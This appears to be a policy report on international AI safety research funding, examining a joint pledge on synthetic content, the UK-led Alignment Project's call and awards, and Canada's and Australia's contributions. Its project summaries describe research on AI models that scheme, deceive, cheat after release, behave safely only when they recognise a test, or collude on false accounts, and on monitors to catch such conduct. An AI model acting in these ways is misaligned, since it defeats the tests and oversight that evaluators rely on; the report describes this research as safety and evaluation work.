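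Synthetic content was nevertheless a deliberate part of the call. The grants website fundsforNGOs advertised the call as the "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content Program". The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund, used almost the same name when it announced the results.

That announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. Their projects were selected from over 100 proposals submitted to this call and to others on biosecurity and cybersecurity. None of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content. For example, Apollo Research received money to build monitors for AI agents that scheme, and the University of Toronto received money to study how groups of AI agents punish each other for breaking rules.

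One of the 11 projects might include some work on watermarks that its title doesn't mention. But the average grant was around $450,000 or a little more, so the promised $1 million would have paid for about two projects on synthetic content, which would be hard to miss in such a short list. The fund seems to have asked for proposals on the subject and then spent its money on other things, perhaps because those proposals were weaker.

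The money probably wasn't additional either. The fund dates from October 2023, over a year before the pledge, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum gives its size as "more than $10 million", as it did on an older page from before the fund changed managers. That wording doesn't rule out a $1 million increase, but nothing suggests one.

The Meridian Institute, which had run the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. The Forum's list of new recipients is dated 11 December 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles to AI safety and security. It doesn't mention any money set aside for synthetic content.

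#### The two foundations

The Knight Foundation promised $3 million for scholarship in line with the agenda. This may include a $750,000 grant that the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2024) announced in December 2024. The timing fits, but the grant supports fellowships, a summit and a new panel on digital literacy as part of a three-year plan. Some of that could lead to research on synthetic content. Nothing shows that Knight counted the grant towards the pledge, and even if it did, $2.25 million would remain unexplained.

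It is also unclear whether the Omidyar Network paid its $250,000, and to whom. Anyone assessing the pledge would have to ask both foundations for a list of the grants they counted.

#### Australia

CSIRO does carry out research on the subject. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (CSIRO, March 2025) describes a study with Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. The researchers tested 16 leading detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The study fits the agenda well and brought together researchers from two countries that had pledged money.

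However, it came out less than four months after the pledge, so the researchers had probably done much of the work beforehand. Adelaide University's *AI-driven sensemaking and Multi-Detector Fusion for Attributing and Detecting Synthetic Media* describes a project in CSIRO's industry PhD programme on combining several detectors. Most current detectors are built for particular techniques of producing fakes, and combining them is meant to cover more techniques. Nothing shows that the A$2.2 million a year paid for this work either.

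The wording of the pledge doesn't make clear whether it involved any new spending. NIST's version of the fact sheet describes the money as Australia's contribution through CSIRO, while the copy on the Commerce Department's website says CSIRO itself "is investing" it. If CSIRO had already budgeted A$2.2 million a year for such research, it could keep the pledge without changing anything.

#### South Korea

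South Korea made the most specific pledge, naming a yearly sum, a fixed period and its own institute's programme. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* lists deepfake detection as one of the institute's subjects but gives no budget or projects. No Korean government document appears to confirm the $7.2 million.

In October 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported that the Korean science ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. At 1,450 won to the dollar, the smaller budget is about $20 million. If the institute's programme belongs to that budget, the promised $1.8 million would be roughly a tenth of it, which should be large enough to be visible.

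South Korea has put money into the subject since the pledge. DigitalToday reports a 30 billion won programme on deepfake crime that runs to 2030. It will fund ways to stop people from making harmful deepfakes, detect them and limit their spread. The programme is new in 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *딥페이크 대응 R&D 민관 실무협의체 구성...범정부 사업 연계*, which covers the first meeting of a working group on deepfake research that spring. The group includes the Korean institute, ministries, the police and the internet companies Kakao and Naver.

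The new programme averages about $4 million a year over five years, more than twice the amount South Korea had promised. But the science ministry and its research funding agency, IITP, run it, whereas the pledged money was to go through the institute. The programme also started too late to account for any spending in 2025. Neither news report connects it with the pledge. South Korea may have met its promise through this programme, met it separately, or quietly dropped it.

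Other Korean deepfake research also has its own funding. In 2025 a team at Sungkyunkwan University developed a detector that placed second in an international competition. The science ministry paid for that work through an existing programme on the harms of digital technology, according to an interview in ZDNet Korea's *AI 역기능 막는 기술 확보가 국가 경쟁력 좌우*.

The same university leads a project with partners in Singapore, including Singapore Management University, to build an online deepfake detection service by August 2028. The project belongs to a Korean government programme for international research, according to ZDNet Korea's *딥브레인AI, 싱가포르와 '글로벌 딥페이크 탐지' 협력…SaaS 플랫폼 구축*. South Korea plans to raise its budget for joint research with foreign institutions on AI and digital technology, including deepfake detection, by 28% in 2027, to 12.4 billion won (about $8.6 million), according to Edaily's *정부,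 AI 국제공동연구 예산 28% 확대…124억원 투입* (2026). South Korea evidently had a way to fund cross-border deepfake research without the Network.

#### Countries that pledged nothing

Some of the members missing from the fact sheet also fund such research. CIFAR (2025), which leads the Canadian institute's research programme, announced that the programme had awarded $700,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, to a two-year project on protecting courts from synthetic content. The team is to produce open-source tools. This award is easier to verify than anything in the pledge because its amount, subject, duration and funding programme are public.

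In Japan, a team led from the National Institute of Informatics is building a platform for studying how fake information spreads and how to prevent it. In *SYNTHETIQ X*, 越前 reported for fiscal 2024 that the platform includes a large collection of real and fake material.

The $11 million is therefore a poor measure of what the Network's members spend on synthetic content. It includes money that might have gone to other subjects and leaves out relevant projects in countries that made no pledge. Without figures for earlier years, it also can't show whether total spending rose. The evidence shows only that three governments and three private funders publicly named the subject as a priority, and that at least one of them then invited proposals on it.

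### Questions to ask about any joint pledge

Most of these problems would have been easy to prevent when the funders drafted the announcement. An official who has to join or assess a joint pledge can ask:

1. How many years does the total cover? In the San Francisco pledge, only Australia and South Korea promised money every year. From the second year, the firm annual amount would have been $3.22 million, less than a third of the headline figure.
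2. What is the least that each funder must spend on the subject? USAID could have kept its promise by paying for one small study of synthetic content and spending the rest on something else.
3. What did each funder spend on the subject in the previous year? If CSIRO had already been spending A$2.2 million, its contribution to any increase would be zero.
4. Which document will prove that the money has moved? For South Korea, it would be a line in a budget followed by a list of projects. For a foundation, a list of grants would do.
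5. Can researchers apply, and will the call match the agenda? The AI Safety Fund's call closed more than five months before the Network published its full agenda.
6. Who will report on all the contributions together, and when? A table published after one year, with the amount each funder had awarded, would have settled most of the uncertainty about the $11 million.
7. What happens if a funder withdraws? The fact sheet has no arrangement for replacing USAID's share, and the other funders had no duty to make up the difference.
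8. Which members are not contributing, and why? Canada pledged no money but helped lead the work on the agenda and later funded a relevant project. A partner like that may be more useful than one that relabels its existing budget.

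## Running one call for proposals with many funders: the Alignment Project

The backers of the Alignment Project invited proposals together, unlike the six funders in the San Francisco pledge. Their call used one application form and one timetable, and it led to grants for named research teams.

The UK's AI Security Institute opened the call on 30 July 2025. The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included the Canadian institute and CIFAR, the British public research funders UKRI and ARIA, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Together they offered grants of up to £1 million per project, up to £5 million in AWS computing credits, and venture capital for companies.

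### From launch to awards

In the first round, teams submitted a short expression of interest, and shortlisted teams then wrote a full application with help from the UK institute's staff. The 2025 dates in this table come from the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*.

| Date | Step | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Call opens | UK institute, through DSIT's online portal |
| 10 September | Deadline for expressions of interest | Applicants |
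| 17 September | Planned date for the shortlist | Research sponsors from the UK institute |
| 17 September to 15 October | Four weeks to prepare a full application | Shortlisted teams, each with a sponsor |
| 15 October | Deadline for full applications | Applicants |
| 5 to 19 November | Planned dates for decisions | A panel without the sponsors, then a selection board |
| February 2026 | Public announcement of the awards | UK government and the UK institute |

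*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed each team 500 words to describe the problem and its solution, 500 for the expected results and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Teams also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. The institute received over 800 applications and planned to send results a week after the deadline. At up to 1,200 words each, the applications could total close to a million words, so a longer form would have made that timetable impossible.

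Research sponsors, who are specialists at the UK institute, judged the eligible proposals on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team could deliver with the money it asked for. A proposal had to pass all five, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Each shortlisted team then worked with one sponsor, who could help narrow the research question, comment on the methods, point out risks and adjust the budget. The call invited researchers who had never worked on alignment, and they probably benefited most from this help, since an economist or physicist with a good idea may not know what the field has already tried.

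The sponsor checked the application before the team submitted it but had no seat on the final panel. The AI Security Institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. But sponsors had already influenced the outcome heavily by judging quality at the first stage, where about seven in eight applications failed. The panel and the funders turned down only about two in five of the rest.

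The guidance mentions scoring by the other funders only for the second stage. A government that joins a call like this to promote a particular subject should ask for a say in the shortlist, because by the time full applications arrive, it can only choose among proposals that the lead institute has selected and helped to write.

The awards became public three months after the last planned decision date. Successful teams evidently heard earlier, because the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced its grant on 10 February. The decisions may have been late, or the government may have delayed the announcement for the AI Impact Summit in India, which was ending when ministers announced the awards. Either way, a partner should allow about seven months between opening a call of this size and naming the winners.

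### How many teams won, and how much

The call drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funders shortlisted 101 and supported 60, a success rate of about 7.5%. The agencies in Europe's Weave scheme aim for 20%.

A low success rate wastes researchers' time, but the two-stage process reduced the waste. Around 700 of the unsuccessful teams had filled in only a short form, and 41 had written a full application. Teams rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback, so a team with a promising but badly explained idea would not have learned how to improve it.

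The fund grew during the round and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, the Australian institute and several private funders had also joined. If every project cost the same, the original £15 million would have covered only about 33 of the 60 projects, so the later money may have paid for nearly half of them.

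An advantage of a joint call is that funders can join, or add money, once they know how many good proposals there are, as some countries did in the WaterWorks2014 water research network. But it is unclear whether the Alignment Project's new partners saw any proposals before they committed.

It is also unclear whether the £27 million was the total available or the amount awarded in the first round. In February 2026 the UK government described it as money available for research, when it still expected to open a second round that summer. A later version of the project's home page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says over £27 million was awarded in the first round to "over 60 projects". By then the UK institute thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026. The funders may have planned to keep some of the money back and then spent it all on the first round, or one of the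 two descriptions may be imprecise. A list of the grants and their amounts would settle the question.

The £27 million total is a mean of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, but a typical team probably received less than that in cash. The total may include the AWS credits. If it includes the full £5 million, £22 million remains, or about £367,000 per project. The AI Security Institute also lists API credits, which pay for the use of a company's AI model, among the help on offer. If the total includes these or any venture capital, the cash share would be lower still.

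Computing credits are also hard to divide among the projects. A team that trains AI models might use hundreds of thousands of pounds' worth, while a team of mathematicians might use none. A credit saves a team money only if the team would otherwise have bought the computing.

Even a mean based on cash alone would be a poor guide to the size of individual grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. For example, 20 grants of £1 million and 40 of £175,000 would also total £27 million, but two-thirds of the teams would receive far less than the mean of £450,000. The median would be more useful to a researcher planning a budget.

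### Where the funded teams work

Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 funded projects came from only eight. If all 42 countries had sent the same number of equally good applications, about 32 would have won at least one grant. A few countries therefore probably sent most of the applications, the best ones, or both. An official would need the number of applications from each country to tell which.

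Announcements by the funders and the winning institutions identify ten projects.

| Country | Projects identified | Lead institutions or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 | University of Toronto (two), University of Alberta (two), LawZero |
| United States | 4 | Stanford (three), economists at Yale and MIT (one) |
| Germany | 1 | ELLIS Institute |

These ten projects are a poor guide to the other 50. None of them is in the UK, although the UK leads the programme and two other UK public research funders support it. Canada looks well represented partly because CIFAR announced its four projects together. It's unclear whether the UK institute's total of 60 includes those four, since the institute later gave the figure as "over 60".

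An official who needs exact national shares can count them from the full list of awardees, which the UK institute published with its announcement. The official will need a rule for international teams. Counting each project only under its host institution's country keeps the total at 60, while counting it under every partner's country better shows who took part. Neither count shows how the money is divided, because one large grant can be worth 20 small ones.

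The 34 countries without a winning project lost little, since the call cost their governments nothing. A government that had paid in would lose more if its researchers won nothing. Whether that can happen depends on who decides which projects each contribution supports.

### Who pays for which project

Under the Alignment Project's rules, each funder pays only for the projects it chooses. The project therefore works more like several separate funds, although it looks like a single fund to applicants.

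An independent panel assesses every full application, and each funder may also review and score it by its own criteria. The funder that supports a project then sets the conditions of the grant. The grant agreement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) applies only to projects that DSIT pays for, and DSIT warned applicants that other funders may use different terms.

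| Source of the money | Form | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, through DSIT | Grant | 4 to 6 months recommended, but at least one project has two years | DSIT's standard agreement, which it does not negotiate |
| CIFAR, for the Canadian institute's research programme | C$165,000 per project, plus computing and expert support | One year, possibly a second | May differ from DSIT's |
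| Private investors | Investment in a company in return for a share of it | Not stated | Set by the investor |

The recommended length for the programme as a whole is 6 to 24 months. The shorter recommendation for UK-funded projects may reflect the government's financial year, which ends in March. A project that began in early December, after a November decision, would have about four months before the financial year ended. The UK institute accepted requests for a later start, including in the next financial year.

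The four Canadian grants are all the same size, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Each is worth roughly £90,000, or a fifth of the programme's mean grant. Two of the winners work with Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and Amii (2026) described their grants as funding from the Canadian institute's research programme at CIFAR. So the Canadian teams applied through a British portal but received grants on a Canadian funder's scale.

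Companies are another exception. Only some of the funders accept applications from them, and extra terms apply, according to the UK government's official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*. A company may be offered an investment in exchange for equity, which makes the investor a part-owner with a share in any later profit. Universities and charities typically receive grants and give up no ownership.

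British subsidy rules may help explain the separate route. An organisation that sells goods or services may be ineligible for a grant if it has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support over three financial years. That limit is well below the £1 million maximum grant.

The Alignment Project is more open than most calls in which each funder keeps its own budget, in that a good team can win funding even if its own government has contributed nothing. DSIT is paying for the German project at the ELLIS Institute, so the UK, unlike many ERA-NET funders, is willing to spend national money on researchers abroad.

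International teams also have less paperwork than in Weave, because the funder signs a single agreement with one host institution, which passes money on to its partners. But the host is then responsible if a partner abroad misuses the money or fails to deliver.

Some contributions may work more like payments into a shared fund. OpenAI, for example, described its money as a grant to "co-fund" the Alignment Project. It is unclear whether OpenAI could choose particular projects or left the choice to the UK institute.

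The guidance for applicants also does not cover what happens when two funders want the same project, or when no funder picks a project that the panel ranked highly. With many funders and only 60 grants, both situations are likely. Partners in a future call should agree on how to handle both cases before it opens, for instance by giving the lead funder first choice and requiring it to consider every highly ranked project that nobody else has taken.

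### What the terms mean for a foreign team

Researchers in any country could apply. Their institution had to pass checks on its legal registration and finances, and a foreign institution could give its own country's registration number. PhD students could work on a project but couldn't lead it unless their host institution employed them. The UK institute offered to look for a host institution for independent researchers.

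Payment is often a harder problem for a foreign team than eligibility. The programme pays monthly in arrears, after the host reports on its progress, so the host has to spend its own money first. For example, a project that costs £450,000 over 18 months spends £25,000 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the end of the month it covers, the host is £50,000 out of pocket for most of the project. If the team does the same work in six months, as the UK institute's recommended length would suggest, that figure rises to £150,000.

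A large university can usually absorb this, while a small charity might have to borrow. The programme may make one advance payment in exceptional cases. A small foreign applicant should ask for this before signing, and should also check which currency the grant is in. If DSIT fixes the amount in sterling and the pound falls by 5% against the euro, a German host that pays its staff in euros has to cover the difference.

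The programme covers 100% of eligible costs. The AI Security Institute counts salaries, materials, small equipment, software, data, computing and travel as eligible. It also accepts overheads such as rent and shared computer systems if they directly support the project. It excludes staff training, lobbying, and equipment mainly for use after the project ends. It can pay a PhD student for work on the project but won't cover a full four-year PhD, so the university needs other money for the remaining years.

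Researchers keep ownership of their results, but they give the Alignment Project a permanent, worldwide licence to use them free of charge. The licence is non-exclusive, so the researchers can still use the results or license them to others. The Alignment Project can also sub-license the results to others.

For a government, this is one of the best parts of the agreement. If the German team builds a better test, a licence on these terms would let the UK institute use it and share it with other national institutes without further negotiation. The same licence is a problem for a university that hopes to sell exclusive rights to a company, because the university can no longer promise that nobody else will use the invention. Because the Alignment Project is a coalition, a partner should also check which body holds the licence and whether every contributor can use it.

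Publication rules are less settled. The AI Security Institute told applicants that restrictions would depend on the project and who funded it. A grant from a public funder may come with few limits, while an investor may want to keep commercially valuable results private. Some alignment research could also help people defeat safeguards, so funders have a reason to review it before publication.

The uncertainty is a problem for university teams because young researchers need publications to find their next job, and some universities don't accept grants that let a funder block publication. At least one team paid by DSIT expects few restrictions, as the ELLIS Institute has said its results will be open source. A foreign team should ask for its own publication terms in writing, including how long a review can take.

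The timetable also gave teams little time to start. They had a week or two to sign the agreement, depending on which version of the guidance they followed, and were expected to begin within two weeks of signing. Hiring a researcher takes longer, especially if the person needs a visa. After applicants complained, the UK institute let them include recruitment time in their plans.

Researchers on short contracts also risk losing their funding if the lead researcher moves to another university, because the agreement then ends and the money doesn't automatically follow. Teams whose leader may soon change jobs should discuss this with the funder beforehand.

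### What the projects study

Alignment research has no single method, and the funded projects come from fields as different as statistics and economics. Several deal with problems that national institutes face in their own testing.

#### Models that know they are being tested

The ELLIS Institute has two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study "test awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model refuses dangerous requests during a test but helps with them in ordinary use, the test gives a false sense of safety.

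The team plans to build datasets and tools for measuring test awareness. It will also train "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a particular fault so they can check whether a detection method finds it. The project also involves examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, then changing that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

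This is probably the most directly useful of the ten identified projects for a national institute. Every institute that tests models needs to know whether its results hold outside the test, and they can all use the same open tools.

#### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on another weakness of testing, which is that it can miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in every million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three million. But a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten failures in that time.

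According to Brooks, Jiang will apply standard statistical tools for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use. One common approach is to test difficult cases far more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimate to account for this. If such methods work for language models, institutes could compare two models that both pass every ordinary test.

The main problem is that the correction depends on knowing how often the difficult cases occur in real use. Companies may have that information, but an outside tester often won't.

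#### Rules and memory for AI systems

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying two branches of economics to the control of AI. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people with their own aims to serve a wider goal. *Information design* is the study of how people's decisions change with what they are allowed to know.

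The team will model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. It will also study "memory design", since developers, unlike employers of human workers, can decide what an AI system remembers. For example, a developer could ask two copies of a system to report on the same event without letting either see the other's answer, much as police question witnesses separately. That would make it harder for the copies to agree on a false account.

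This work is further from practical use than a new test would be. Economic models usually assume that participants have fairly stable goals, and it is uncertain how well that describes current AI systems. But the project brings leading economists to a subject that few of them have worked on, which was one of the aims of the call.

#### More predictable training

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how AI models learn. During training, a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors. Many different versions of the model can do equally well on the training data, but some may behave badly in new situations. It is hard to predict which version the optimiser will reach.

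The researchers will test an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. It can't guarantee a particular outcome, but knowing the odds might help researchers shift them towards safer models. The AI Security Institute expects the team to find out whether the method works at a meaningful scale and gives practical control over training. A negative result would also be useful, because it would save others from pursuing the same idea.

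Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

#### An AI system without aims of its own

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. The system also tracks where information came from and how reliable it is.

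Bengio is also one of the expert advisers on the Alignment Project's research focus. That doesn't mean he had any part in the award, and the UK institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this one. In a small field, the best advisers will often have links to applicants, so a joint fund should publish who stayed out of which decisions.

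### Results so far

It is too early to judge the programme by its findings. The Canadian grants run for a year from early 2026, and the German project should continue until about early 2028. Only projects of four to six months are likely to have finished by October 2026, and papers often appear months after the work ends. In August 2026, the Alignment Project's home page gave the number of grants and the total sum but reported no findings.

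Each team must submit a final report, which the Alignment Project's staff will use to check whether the team achieved what it agreed to do. The application guidance includes no commitment to publish these reports, so outsiders may have to look for papers, software and datasets one project at a time.

Separate budgets make that search harder. A Canadian team might credit CIFAR and a German team DSIT, without either mentioning the Alignment Project. The partners could easily solve this by asking every team to cite the same programme name and grant number in its papers, and by keeping one public list of results.

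## Joining as a smaller partner: Canada and Australia in the Alignment Project

The UK and Canada were the only governments among the Alignment Project's first backers. On 30 July 2025, the day the call opened, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million. The money would go through CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the institute's grants for university researchers.

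Canada's C$1 million seems to have stayed in Canada, although the announcement described it as a contribution to the UK institute's project. In February 2026 CIFAR awarded grants to four Canadian teams and counted them as part of its own programme for the Canadian institute, which then had 16 projects, as Brooks reported.

CIFAR had made the earmark public from the start. On 5 August, five weeks before applications closed, Davidson (2025) wrote in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the Canadian institute was contributing "up to $1 million specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". The government's announcement gave the contribution as C$1 million, without "up to", and the difference affects how much Canada has to spend.

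### The Canadian projects

Each of the four teams receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year.

| Lead researcher | Question |
|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin, University of Toronto | Can game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, give provable guarantees against bad behaviour when several AI agents work together? |
| Linglong Kong, University of Alberta | Can further training reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive after its release? |
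| Yonatan Kahn, University of Toronto | Do AI models learn the real rules behind their training data? |
| Bei Jiang, University of Alberta | How often does a model fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch? |

Kahn will train models on simulated data from particle physics. The researchers wrote the simulation, so they know the exact rules that produced the data. They can therefore tell more easily whether a model has found those rules than they could with ordinary text or images, where nobody knows the exact rules.

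Developers often respond to a model's bad behaviour by training it further. Kong wants to find out whether such training can be trusted as a safety measure, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. The project could produce an answer that a government can act on.

A fifth Canadian project, by the Montreal non-profit LawZero, is among the Alignment Project's 60 winners. It is unclear who pays for it. The AI Security Institute described the project when it announced the awards but didn't name the funder. CIFAR probably isn't paying, at least through its programme for the Canadian institute. That programme had 12 projects at the end of 2025, and the four in the table bring it to 16, which leaves no room for a fifth.

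LawZero's money therefore probably comes from the UK or one of the private funders. At the exchange rate in the Canadian announcement, the programme's grants range from about C$91,000 to C$1.8 million. If LawZero's grant is near the top of that range, Canadian researchers are getting more from the other funders than Canada promised to contribute.

### How far C$1 million goes

The Government of Canada reported the project's total funding at launch as C$29 million, or £15.9 million, a rate of C$1.82 to the pound. At that rate, Canada's C$1 million contribution is worth about £548,000. It made up 3.4% of the launch total and about 2% of the £27 million the project had by February 2026.

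The programme's mean grant is £450,000. At that size, Canada's money would have funded one project and a small part of another. CIFAR instead made much smaller grants and funded four projects.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for AI safety research, of which CIFAR gave C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. The C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project is equivalent to less than 4% of the whole award but more than 40% of what CIFAR gave to those projects.

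Four grants of C$165,000 cost C$660,000, and renewing all of them at the same rate for a possible second year would double that.

| Renewals | Total cost | Compared with C$1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | C$660,000 | C$340,000 left over |
| Two of the four | C$990,000 | C$10,000 left over |
| All four | C$1,320,000 | C$320,000 short |

The remaining C$340,000 would cover two renewals so closely that CIFAR may have planned for them. But neither Brooks nor Amii, the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, reported how many teams could get a second year or where any extra money would come from. CIFAR could use part of its C$27 million, or it could divide the C$340,000 equally, giving each team C$85,000, about half of its first-year grant.

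CIFAR will have to decide soon, since the first year ends in early 2027. The decision matters to the teams because a researcher offered a one-year job has to start looking for another within months, and may choose a two-year job elsewhere instead.

Until CIFAR renews a grant, Canada's firm contribution is C$660,000, or about 1.3% of the £27 million, although Brooks's article is headlined *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. An official comparing partners should use C$660,000 for awards and C$1 million for the pledge.

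### Spending the same money at home

Eight weeks before the Alignment Project opened, CIFAR announced ten one-year AI safety grants of C$100,000 each, with no foreign partner (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

| | Catalyst grants, June 2025 | Alignment Project grants, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 4 |
| Grant per project | C$100,000 for one year | C$165,000 for one year, possibly two |
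| Total for the first year | C$1 million | C$660,000 |
| Subjects | AI safety in general, including misinformation and automated chemistry labs | Alignment |
| Extra help | Not stated in detail | Computing and expert support |

The two options would support similar numbers of researchers. Each Catalyst grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (recent PhD graduates), so C$1 million can support 20 of them for a year. At the same cost per person, six years' worth of Alignment Project grants would also support about 20. Canada was therefore choosing mainly between many small teams and a few larger ones.

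Canada also funded alignment research without the UK, through the Catalyst grants. One went to Gillian Hadfield, who is using debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. Another went to Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, to study the hidden reasons behind an AI system's decisions. He hopes to use the results to build a monitor for AI agents.

A domestic grant can also go to a team with members abroad. One of the further Catalyst projects that CIFAR announced in March 2026 included researchers from Cornell University and from two organisations outside Canada's universities, FAR.AI and Goodfire, alongside people in Montreal and Toronto.

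The joint call may have reached one researcher whom CIFAR's usual programme would have missed, the physicist Kahn, though a single case is weak evidence. All ten Catalyst teams in June 2025 included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supports under the national AI strategy. Brooks's article on the Alignment Project gives that title to Jin, Kong and Jiang but not to Kahn. Amii described all four winners as chairs, but CIFAR is the better authority on its own appointments.

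It's too early to compare what the two sets of grants have produced. The money for both seems to have come from the same source. If CIFAR paid for the Alignment Project grants out of its existing C$27 million, Canada's total spending on AI safety research did not rise. The joint fund would then have moved money from some other safety topic to alignment, which may still have been a good decision.

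### What Canada got by paying

The call was open to teams from every country, so Canadian researchers could have applied even if Canada had contributed nothing. Germany isn't among the named backers, but DSIT is paying for the German project at the ELLIS Institute.

So a fair assessment of the C$1 million has to leave out everything that a Canadian team could have had for free.

| Benefit | Available without paying? |
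|---|---|
| The right to apply | Yes |
| Help from a UK specialist in writing the full application | Yes, for any shortlisted team |
| Computing credits and expert support during the project | Yes, in principle, for any winning team |
| Some Canadian winners | Likely but not certain |
| Money reserved for Canadian projects | No |
| A say in which projects the Canadian money supports | No |
| A shortlist that CIFAR can use without running its own call | No |
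| A place among the project's official backers | No |

#### Assured awards

The value of the earmark depends on how many of the four Canadian teams other funders would have supported without it. If they would have supported all four, Canada's money freed theirs for projects elsewhere, and if they would have supported none, it paid for four projects that would not otherwise have been funded. They might also have supported only some of the teams, and the panel's scores would help to estimate how many.

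Canada probably needed a guarantee less than most countries because it has many AI researchers. A country with few applicants is more likely to win nothing. About 7.5% of all applications succeeded. If each application had that chance independently, a country with ten applications would have a 46% chance of getting no award. With 40 applications, the chance would fall to about 4%.

An earmark can also disadvantage the researchers it is meant to help. The four Canadian teams each got about £90,000 for the first year, in a programme that offered up to £1 million per project. If other funders assumed that CIFAR would fund the Canadian teams, a strong team may have received less than it could have won in open competition. This is only a possibility, because it is unclear how much the four teams originally requested. LawZero's award suggests that other funders were at least willing to consider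 Canadian projects.

#### Review

Under the selection process in the AI Security Institute's guidance, CIFAR could choose from Canadian proposals that UK specialists had already shortlisted and helped to improve.

This saved CIFAR the cost of running a separate alignment call, though CIFAR already had a grant programme and people to run it. A country with neither would save more. CIFAR may have benefited more from the UK specialists' knowledge of the field than from their time.

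#### Computing and expert support

Brooks reported that the four teams would get specialised computing and expert support in addition to funding. It's unclear whether the computing and support come from the Alignment Project's shared offer or from CIFAR.

Split equally among the 60 projects, the full £5 million of AWS credits would give each about £83,000 (C$152,000), nearly as much as a Canadian team's cash grant for the year, though the actual shares will be very unequal.

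These benefits could easily be worth more to a team than the difference between C$100,000 and C$165,000. But AWS supplies the credits free, according to its managing director's statement, which DSIT published at launch, and the UK institute offered them to winners from any country. Canada can count them as a return on its payment only if its four teams would not have won without that payment.

The AI Security Institute told applicants to expect monthly calls with their research sponsor as part of the expert support. Over a one-year grant, each Canadian team would have about 12 conversations with somebody who knows what the UK institute needs.

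#### A closer tie with the UK

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, presented the contribution as a partnership between the Canadian and UK institutes. Being a named backer can help a small institute because it gives staff a reason to speak to the UK team regularly and may make it easier for them to suggest topics for the next funding call.

The UK and Canada had already announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, 14 months before the call opened, so the payment didn't create the relationship. Canada's C$1 million may have strengthened it, but nothing suggests that the UK would have stopped cooperating without the money.

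The clearest benefit for Canada was a selection of Canadian alignment projects that UK specialists had already examined. That seems a reasonable return for C$660,000, all of which went to Canadian teams. The same amount would have been too much to pay mainly for the right to take part.

### Australia's contribution

Australia joined by February 2026 through the AI Safety Institute in its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK government and the UK institute both listed it as a backer when they announced the awards, but neither said how much it had contributed, whether the contribution was cash or in kind, or whether it had reserved any money for Australian researchers.

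The published totals set only a loose upper limit on Australia's contribution. The project grew by £12 million in its first months, and £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI. The remaining £6.4 million includes any money from Australia, Microsoft and three other new partners, as well as any increases from the original backers. Australia could therefore have given anything from no cash to a few million pounds.

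It is also unclear who received any Australian money. The UK institute's full list of awardees would show whether any Australian teams received awards, but as LawZero's case shows, an award to an Australian team wouldn't prove that Australia funded it.

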